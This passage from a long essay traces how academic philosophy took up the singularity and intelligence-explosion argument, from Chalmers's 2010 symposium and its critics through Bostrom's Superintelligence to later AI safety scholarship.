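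Modis called this the best attempt he had seen to quantify complexity, but objected that nobody would accept a jet engine as a thousand times more complex than a mammal. He also objected that cycling came out ten times as complex as playing the violin, though Chaisson's figures put the ratio at four. Characteristically, he saw S-curves beginning in the data and predicted an imminent slowdown.

A more serious difficulty is that Chaisson's measure leaves out most of what has changed in computing. In his own list, a laptop scores only about four times as high as ENIAC, a room-sized computer of the 1940s, and slightly lower than a Cray supercomputer of the 1970s. Yet the laptop calculates at least a million times as fast as ENIAC. A machine that did the same work with half the power would score half as much. The measure can therefore neither support nor undermine a claim about intelligence. The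 upward trend has continued all the same. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 processors, used for AI, draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so it scores roughly three times as high as the laptop.

The history of other transitions also gives little reason for calm. Earlier transitions were natural and numerous, but that doesn't show whether the species already present survived them, and Chaisson himself wrote that evolution has few winners and mostly losers.

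### Belief without evidence

The remaining sceptics charged believers with relying on faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines fideism as the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even opposed to it. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello applied the word to anyone who believes in a momentous future event without adequate evidence. They said the singularity might still happen, but criticised the people who believe in it.

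They recognised two acceptable grounds for believing in the singularity. The rationalist ground is a proof or, on a more moderate standard, an argument that makes the conclusion evident, and the empiricist ground is direct observation. In an earlier abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord argued that believers have neither, and that observation counts against them because a bright toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse.

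The chapter attacks Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI, to show that the rationalist case fails. It uses the supposition from Bringsjord's symposium reply that human minds can do more than any Turing machine and AI cannot. Here the supposition only has to be possible, because its possibility makes the premise less than certain. The three also complain that believers never specify how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence.

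Vinge replied that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that science's combination of reasoning and experiment is seldom available for questions about future technology, so planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind a little fideism in entrepreneurs, because without it the world would have fewer failures but would also lose many innovations. He answered the complaint about definitions with the example of a machine that passes Turing's test of human-like conversation and then runs much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected real superhuman intelligence to involve much more than speed.

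Michael Anissimov, a futurist writer, attacked the supposition about human minds. He saw no evidence that the brain does anything a Turing machine could not, and compared the idea to earlier beliefs that humans are separate from the animal kingdom or have immaterial souls. His objection makes the supposition unlikely but doesn't refute the argument, which requires only that the supposition be possible.

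A better answer is that an uncertain premise can still be well supported. Astronomers who forecast an asteroid strike next century can neither prove nor observe it, but they infer it from orbits and physics, and nobody accuses them of faith. Bringsjord and his colleagues were right that doubts accumulate along a chain of premises. If each of Chalmers's three premises had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance of all three would be about 51 percent. That would be too low for certainty, but far too high to dismiss the argument as fideism. Their charge does apply to people who were sure of the singularity, or who predicted its date without arguing for it.

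The observation about toddlers is now out of date, because language models converse fluently on almost any subject. They also routinely do what the paper proposed as a test, which is to write a program from a function described in ordinary mathematical notation. By the empiricist standard, people can therefore observe a good part of what the first premise predicted, though not yet superintelligence.

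### Software immortality

Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, called the hope that people will live forever as software "technological supernaturalism" and found close parallels to it in religion. Kurzweil expected intelligence to turn much of the matter in the universe into computing material and so fill the universe with "spirit". Tipler expected a godlike intelligence at the end of time to love us and bring the dead back as simulations. Proudfoot compared such claims with Jewish and Christian teachings on resurrection, including the medieval philosopher Maimonides's view that God could return the soul to the body for another long life.

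She also challenged the hope directly. She argued that if two back-ups of a person would both be mere copies, a single back-up is a mere copy too. This objection is part of the wider dispute about survival. She also saw no reason to think that a superintelligence would want to resurrect anybody. She used terror management theory to explain why people believe it anyway. The theory holds that people protect themselves from the fear of death by believing in some form of continued existence.

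Heylighen agreed about the parallels and argued that religion had directly inspired the technological version. He noted that Tipler had first presented his ideas as pure science and later turned out to be a devout Christian. But he dismissed her treatment of identity as "analytic nitpicking". Personal identity is vague and changes over time, he argued, so strict logical rules do not fit it. He considered himself the same person as forty years earlier because the rough outline of his body and personality had continued. A simulation created decades after his death would lack his body and surroundings. Gradually replacing his body parts with electronic ones might preserve him, if the new parts kept him in close contact with the world.

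Heylighen's own answer depends on the kind of distinction he complained about, since he counted gradual replacement as survival and later reconstruction as death. The question matters to someone deciding whether to have their brain scanned. Nobody has yet uploaded a person, so neither view has been tested. The predictions about AI that Proudfoot cited have had mixed results. Goertzel thought a coordinated effort could produce a singularity by about 2016, but neither happened. Kurzweil's forecast that machines would pass Turing's test by 2029 now looks cautious.

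### Does a likeness to religion matter?

Steinhart saw the same parallels but drew a different lesson. In his symposium article, he argued that the singularity raises questions in metaphysics and the philosophy of religion as well as the philosophy of mind. He suggested that many things that once belonged to revealed religion now fall within computer science. Philosophers thinking about minds vastly greater than ours, or about created worlds, can therefore draw on centuries of earlier work.

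That work can also be used against him. Steinhart had argued in 2008 that perfected posthumans would recognise a duty to simulate all lesser civilisations. Proudfoot replied that this treats them as improved humans. Many theologians who try to explain why God permits evil insist that people cannot infer what a divine mind would think right, and she applied the same caution to posthumans. This religious precedent improves the discussion, whichever side one takes.

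Scholars of religion have made a stronger claim about origins. Geraci wrote in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that belief in transcendent machines and uploading results from widespread Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson trace the structure of this belief to ancient texts such as 2 Baruch and Revelation.

Even if this history is correct, it does not make the belief false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it resembled the biblical creation. Most accepted it after astronomers in the 1960s discovered radiation left over from the early universe. Proudfoot conceded in a footnote that a psychological explanation no more falsifies the singularity hypothesis than it does the claims of religion.

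However, a religious origin can change how much other people's belief counts as evidence. If some people would expect a singularity whether or not one was likely, because it promises them eternal life, their expectation is no evidence that one is coming, and an outsider has to examine their arguments instead. This matters most for claims with little argument behind them, such as Tipler's belief that a future intelligence will love us, and much less for Chalmers's premises about designing machines, which contain no promise of survival and can be assessed without knowing what anyone hopes for.

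## Whether academic attention gave the idea legitimacy or distance

Academic attention can legitimize an idea by making it acceptable for academics to publish on the subject, by lending it the standing of journals and university presses, or by supplying better reasons to believe it. The first two can happen without the third. For example, university presses publish historians' work on astrology, but this doesn't make horoscopes any more reliable.

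Distance from the futurist movement can also mean several things. Philosophers could have separated the intelligence explosion from the dates futurists predicted, from the movement's people and institutes, or from the hope of living forever as software. The argument for an intelligence explosion is separate from the predicted dates and from immortality if its premises could still be true after both the predictions and the hope had failed. Author lists show how much the people in the academic debate overlapped with those in the movement. Legitimacy can also reduce distance, because a publisher that prints work by the movement's own members gives them standing and brings the academic debate closer to them.

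### What supporters hoped for

Chalmers wanted to make the discussion more rigorous and to interest academics who might contribute to it. Some of the movement's followers had a more practical hope. On LessWrong around 2011, one user wrote that the main problem for ideas about the singularity was getting people to take them seriously, rather than answering their arguments. Another thought the coming symposium would help junior academics who were already interested but lacked "social permission to publish". The user who summarised Chalmers's paper for the forum noted that sympathetic authors could now cite a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind.

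Others expected critics to bring up Chalmers's work on zombies. Only 27 percent of respondents to the 2009 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards his view that the mind is not wholly physical. One user replied that this made his support good news, because it showed that people on both sides of the dispute about the mind took the singularity seriously. Critics could make little use of his view of consciousness against the argument itself, which defines intelligence by behaviour.

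Early publicity suggested that eight well-known people had agreed to write for the symposium, but only Dennett, Prinz, McDermott and Kurzweil did. The other four were the philosophers Ned Block and Paul Churchland, the novelist Robert Sawyer and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. They may have run out of time, so their absence is weak evidence of their opinions.

Hutter wrote in his reply to Chalmers that these ideas had taken decades to move from science fiction to popular science magazines and finally to serious philosophers. In March 2013 he endorsed the volume by Eden and colleagues, welcoming the singularity as a "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable topic". A sceptic could agree, since this concerns only whether the subject deserves research. But Hutter agreed with essentially everything in Chalmers's article, so his view is weak evidence of what other academics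 thought.

Hanson was less impressed. He granted that Chalmers had drawn a wider audience to important issues, but doubted that the analysis added much for anyone who already knew that historical growth pointed to vastly greater mental capacities and that generations often come into conflict. Chalmers did present little new evidence, but his numbered premises give a critic more to work with than an extrapolated trend does.

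Some readers also doubted the journal's standing. In the comments on *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*, readers who had hoped to gain status from the symposium were dismayed to find Tipler's article in it. One wondered whether the Singularity Institute should still want to publish in philosophy journals if its work would appear beside such articles. Another explained that editors of special issues often solicit the articles and ask for few corrections, though he did not know whether these editors had. A third found a ranking that put the journal above *Noûs* and *Ethics*, two of the most respected in philosophy, and suspected that the ranking was broken. After a misunderstanding involving the editors, the journal also printed a faulty draft of McDermott's reply, one of the few replies that examined the argument closely.

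### How the 26 replies divided

Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the 28 authors. The other eleven included a physicist, a neuroscientist, an economist and two writers. He estimated that about four articles endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. He did not place Brown's article, which was about consciousness.

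Little of the firm support in these verdicts came from philosophy. The table sorts the verdicts by the authors' fields and counts Shulman and Bostrom's article under philosophy because Bostrom is a philosopher.

| Field | In favour | Sympathetic | Mildly sceptical | Wholly sceptical | Unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI research | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

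AI researchers, among them Kurzweil, wrote three of the four articles in favour, and Tipler wrote the fourth. No academic philosopher who replied to Chalmers endorsed the singularity outright.

Chalmers thought that twelve of the articles were mainly about whether there would be AI or a singularity, and eight of those were sceptical. Of the fourteen on other subjects, such as consciousness, personal identity and safety, eleven were in favour or sympathetic. Much of the apparent support therefore came from authors who took the possibility of AI or a singularity as the starting point for a different question.

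The count is better evidence that academics could acceptably discuss the idea than of what they thought of it, because Awret invited some of the authors and the others chose to submit. Well-known researchers were willing to discuss the idea in print, and some spent many pages attacking it, which is also a way of taking it seriously. The count is poor evidence that the argument had passed a severe test, because only three of the seven wholly sceptical authors engaged with it in detail.

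### Members of the movement in academic print

According to the contents list, eight people wrote for both the symposium and the Springer volume, *The Singularity Hypothesis*: Bringsjord, Goertzel, Hanson, Heylighen, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Steinhart and Yampolskiy. Two of them came from the movement, Kurzweil as its most famous author and Goertzel as a former director of research at the Singularity Institute. A looser definition would bring the total to four by adding Hanson, who had debated the subject on the Extropians list, and Yampolskiy, who had been a visiting fellow at the institute. Bringsjord was one of the movement's harshest critics.

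The institute's staff had a larger part in the book than in the journal. In the journal, Shulman co-wrote one of the 26 replies. In the Springer volume, five people who worked or had worked for the institute (Muehlhauser, Salamon, Helm, Yudkowsky and Anissimov) wrote or co-wrote three of the 20 chapters and two of the 21 comments. Eden and colleagues described the contributions as peer-reviewed, so these authors gained a credential that their own websites could not give them, but the book also printed a critic's comment after each of the three chapters.

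Futurists welcomed this arrangement. Aubrey de Grey, who works on reversing ageing, praised the book for giving scepticism a whole section instead of a token chapter. David Wood, the chair of London Futurists, hoped it marked the start of a rigorous field called "Singularity Studies". The publisher's page includes both endorsements, along with those of a historian, a philosopher and an IBM engineer.

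In January 2013 the movement's best-known institute dropped "singularity" from its name, changing from the Singularity Institute to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, a separate organisation co-founded by Kurzweil, had bought the Singularity Summit, and that the similar names would cause confusion. It chose a very general name partly because researchers had warned that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" one. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) announced a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

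The researchers' unease suggests that Chalmers's article had not made the word "singularity" respectable among the people the institute most wanted to hire. It also shows that some of the distance between the argument and the movement came from inside the movement, for commercial and practical reasons, rather than from philosophers.

### Dates and the hope of immortality

Chalmers distanced the argument from the movement's forecasts much more than from its people. Kurzweil predicted a singularity around 2045. If that year passes without one, his forecast will have failed, but Chalmers's conclusion will not have been refuted, because it allows centuries. This longer timeframe protected the argument from the movement's record of missed dates but gave people little guidance on when to act.

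Bostrom made a similar break in 2014. He observed that since the 1940s the expected arrival of human-level machines had been receding by one year per year. He thought two decades was a "sweet spot" for predictions of radical change, because it is near enough to attract attention and far enough away to allow for unknown breakthroughs. It may also be about as long as a forecaster's remaining career, so a failed prediction would do little harm to the forecaster's reputation.

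Immortality took longer to drop out of the debate. Awret divided the target article into three parts, the last of which was about the place of humans after a singularity, especially uploading. Chalmers discussed the movement's best-known hope, survival through uploading, at length in the same article as the intelligence explosion. Hutter's reply also described the "Immortalists", loosely connected communities whose organisations were "sprouting like mushrooms", though he did not base his analysis on their hopes. Chalmers's premises about superintelligence never depended on uploading, but only later did philosophers write about AI risk without discussing survival as software.

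### Bostrom's choice of words

Bostrom, a philosopher who had belonged to the movement, made the sharpest break with its vocabulary. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he complained that people had used "singularity" confusedly, in many different senses, and that the word had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He stopped using it and kept "intelligence explosion". He also put little weight on historical growth curves, the kind of evidence Kurzweil's readers knew best.

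Chalmers had dealt with the same confusion by keeping the word and giving it one meaning. Many later academics kept it too. Murray Shanahan published *The Technological Singularity* with MIT Press in 2015, and Imperial College London's announcement of the book described the topic as having moved from science fiction to "serious debate". In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued against expecting the singularity soon. He defined it as the point at which a machine that can redesign itself starts to become exponentially more intelligent. The collection *AI and the Singularity* includes papers from 2017 and 2018, several of them sceptical.

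Whether a writer uses the word "singularity" is a poor guide to what the writer believes. Walsh and Thorstad both used it in the titles of sceptical papers, while Bostrom avoided it in a book that treats an intelligence explosion as a serious danger. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Hutter co-wrote, uses "technological singularity" in a heading about whether AI will lead to one and "intelligence explosion" in the discussion that follows. After 2014, writers who wanted to discuss Good's argument without the movement's associations had a well-known precedent for doing so.

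### Reviews and later citations

The Springer volume, edited by Eden and colleagues, received some ordinary academic attention. *Minds and Machines* printed a four-page review of it in 2014. But Brundage (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, ranked the book far above everything before it, finding it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive. He wrote that the subject had mostly been confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. He cited the Springer volume as an example of an edited volume and did not mention Chalmers.

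Later literature reviews often passed over Chalmers' target article as well. For the claim that self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, *AGI Safety Literature Review* cites Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hutter's symposium article. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini call AI safety an academic discipline that includes "speculative theoretical work", and their examples of such work begin with Bostrom's book. Chalmers had suspected that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off, so it is a real change that philosophers now count speculation as part of a discipline. These references are a small sample, however, and an article can shape a debate through people who read it but cite something newer.

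Not all readers outside philosophy valued the rigour. After Imprint Academic reissued the symposium as a book, a review on the website Fourmilab, *Reading List* (2017), took the prospect of superhuman machines seriously but dismissed most of the philosophers' chapters as word games. The reviewer thought the important questions, including whether an upload would be the same person, were matters for experiment. An experiment could settle whether machines become superintelligent, but not whether someone survives uploading, since a perfect copy would report survival either way.

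Wilks (2019), a computer scientist lecturing at Gresham College in London, objected that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without a detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes. He accepted that philosophers could usefully criticise AI, as Dreyfus and Dennett had done. He observed that Joseph Weizenbaum had also warned people about his own chatbot, ELIZA, but "at least he built it first". For Wilks, then, a philosopher's reputation did not make their forecasts about engineering credible. The same criticism applies to Chalmers's rough estimate of how soon people could emulate a brain.

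Springer returned to the subject with *The Technological Singularity* (Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which shifted the focus from whether a singularity would occur to what people should do about the risk. Yampolskiy and former MIRI researcher Kaj Sotala wrote the two opening chapters, on dangers and responses. Other contributors asked whether anyone could patent the singularity and what people could learn about it from psychoanalysis. The publisher describes the four editors as two computer scientists, an economist and a researcher at Bostrom's institute.

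This book shows academia moving closer to the movement's people. One chapter collects insights from blogs, with Yudkowsky among its authors, and an appendix reprints Vinge's 1993 essay. An academic press was now publishing the kind of material that Chalmers had hoped to replace with more rigorous work.

### Floridi against two churches

The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi rejected the idea of a singularity altogether in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), which he wrote for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association. He described a "Church of Singularitarians" whose members believe that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that the present generation has a primary duty to prevent it or make it benign. He considered this a faith that no evidence could refute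 and that distracted rich societies from poverty, war and environmental damage.

Floridi answered three defenses he attributed to believers in the singularity. Some say only that *if* superintelligence appeared, people would be in trouble. He agreed, but added that they would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. Others say that superintelligence is possible, which he accepted only in the sense that it involves no contradiction. Still others point to Moore's law. He replied with a joke from *The Economist*, which had calculated that turkeys, having grown from 13 pounds in 1929 to over 30, would be as big as people in 150 years and dwarf the planet within 6,000.

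These are good replies to careless enthusiasts, but they do not answer Chalmers, who gave reasons for thinking that human-level AI would be built without relying on Moore's law. Nobody has offered comparable reasons for expecting the Four Horsemen. As for distraction, Chalmers wanted a hundred people to think about a singularity, which would leave nearly everyone else free to work on poverty.

Floridi did not discuss Chalmers in the essay. Five years after the target article, a professional philosopher could still attack the singularity in a philosophical publication without addressing the most careful argument for it. The believers Floridi named were Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and he complained that they had managed to "transform a joke into a real concern" with their testimonials. If he was right about the cause, the idea owed its public legitimacy in 2015 to celebrities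 rather than philosophers.

Floridi was just as critical of the "Church of AItheists", whose members, among them Searle, hold that computers can never think and conclude that there is nothing to worry about. He thought both sides were missing the real change, which was that machines with no understanding were outperforming people at more and more tasks. This was a perceptive description of 2015, but he was less perceptive in calling any concern about superintelligence "laughable" on the grounds that nobody knew how to begin building true AI. He bet that no program would win the gold medal in the Loebner Prize, a conversation contest, before July 2018. None did, but fluent chatbots arrived less than five years later.

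Luciano Floridi still objected to the idea when it was called an "intelligence explosion" instead of the singularity. His 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* quoted Good's argument in full and assigned everyone who believed in such an explosion to the same church. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence reacted similarly to Bostrom. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), he described the singularity as the book's "back story", although Bostrom had given up the word. In *Future of AI 5* (2016), he called belief in the singularity "science expressing itself as religion" and observed that people who promise it hold posts in leading companies and top universities. He saw those posts as a sign of the movement's influence rather than its separation from scholarship.

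The biographical evidence for continuity is good. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, presents his book as the most visible response to ideas he met two decades earlier, when he became a transhumanist. Some critics of existential risk research argue that the whole field gives scholarly form to the technology industry's fantasies, and they say the same of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. These histories explain why certain people asked the question and who paid them to study it, but they do not determine the answer. Thorstad worked on the same question and reached a sceptical conclusion.

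Two other studies trace the disagreement to background assumptions. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, compared Floridi's and Bostrom's writings as narratives and argued that how they chose to describe AI strongly affects how people think about humanity. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argued that debates about whether AI will transform society are best understood as subjective disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not as objective ones about the machines. Their argument fits the dispute between Hanson and Chalmers, who interpreted the same record of growth differently. It fits less well now that companies measure how much research their AI systems can do, because those measurements bear directly on whether machines can improve machines.

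### From the singularity to AI safety

The legitimacy that LessWrong's users had hoped for in 2011 is easiest to see in the 2020s. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023. The fellows wrote eighteen papers, obtained $50,000 for a workshop and created a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which Kirk-Giannini edited with Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. *Philosophical Studies* is a leading general journal, and publishing there carries more weight among philosophers than publishing in a special issue on consciousness.

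Most of this work has a different subject from the target article. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024), for example, considers whether machines that follow moral rules would be safe, a question that would matter even if self-improvement soon reached a limit. Thorstad's argument against the singularity hypothesis, in the same journal, is closer to the older debate.

In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne revived the format of the 2012 symposium, with a target article, commentaries and a reply. Their article set out four ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) explains that they began by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looked for outcomes in which something saves it. In their reply, they accepted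 that a machine might want some power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction. Fifteen years after Chalmers had to spend much of his article arguing that very powerful machines were possible at all, philosophers could start by assuming them.

The earlier philosophy probably did not cause this. CAIS justified its fellowship by citing dramatic improvements in AI and the youth of the field, and those improvements would have happened whatever philosophers had written in 2010. Like the Singularity Institute, CAIS is an organisation with a mission, and it helped bring about academic work. Outside funding does not make the papers worse, but it means that philosophers did not take up the subject entirely on their own initiative.

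### If Chalmers had not written the article

Bostrom's institute at Oxford would probably have made the subject respectable without Chalmers's 2010 target article. Bostrom had written about superintelligence in 1998, and the institute had published its study of brain emulation in 2008. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) called him a frequent collaborator and reported that he was writing "a scholarly monograph on machine superintelligence". Nothing suggests that he needed Chalmers's article to pursue this work.

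Bostrom's book also had consequences that seem larger than any that followed from the symposium. Brundage noted that Gates and Musk had recommended it, and that Musk had since given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million that would go to a centre led by Bostrom.

The two histories are partly connected, though. Bostrom's institute co-sponsored Chalmers's lecture at Oxford, and *Superintelligence* reuses the analysis of evolution and luck that Bostrom and Shulman had published in the symposium. Bostrom had helped to found the World Transhumanist Association, so a sceptical colleague could treat his interest as part of an existing commitment. That objection was harder to make against Chalmers, who had made his name on consciousness and whose reputation did not depend on whether machines became superintelligent.

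The argument's form is the part most likely to have been lost. Bostrom's book surveys many paths but does not reduce the case to a few premises that readers must accept or reject. Thorstad had to answer Bostrom's reasons one by one, but he could go straight to Chalmers's proportionality thesis.
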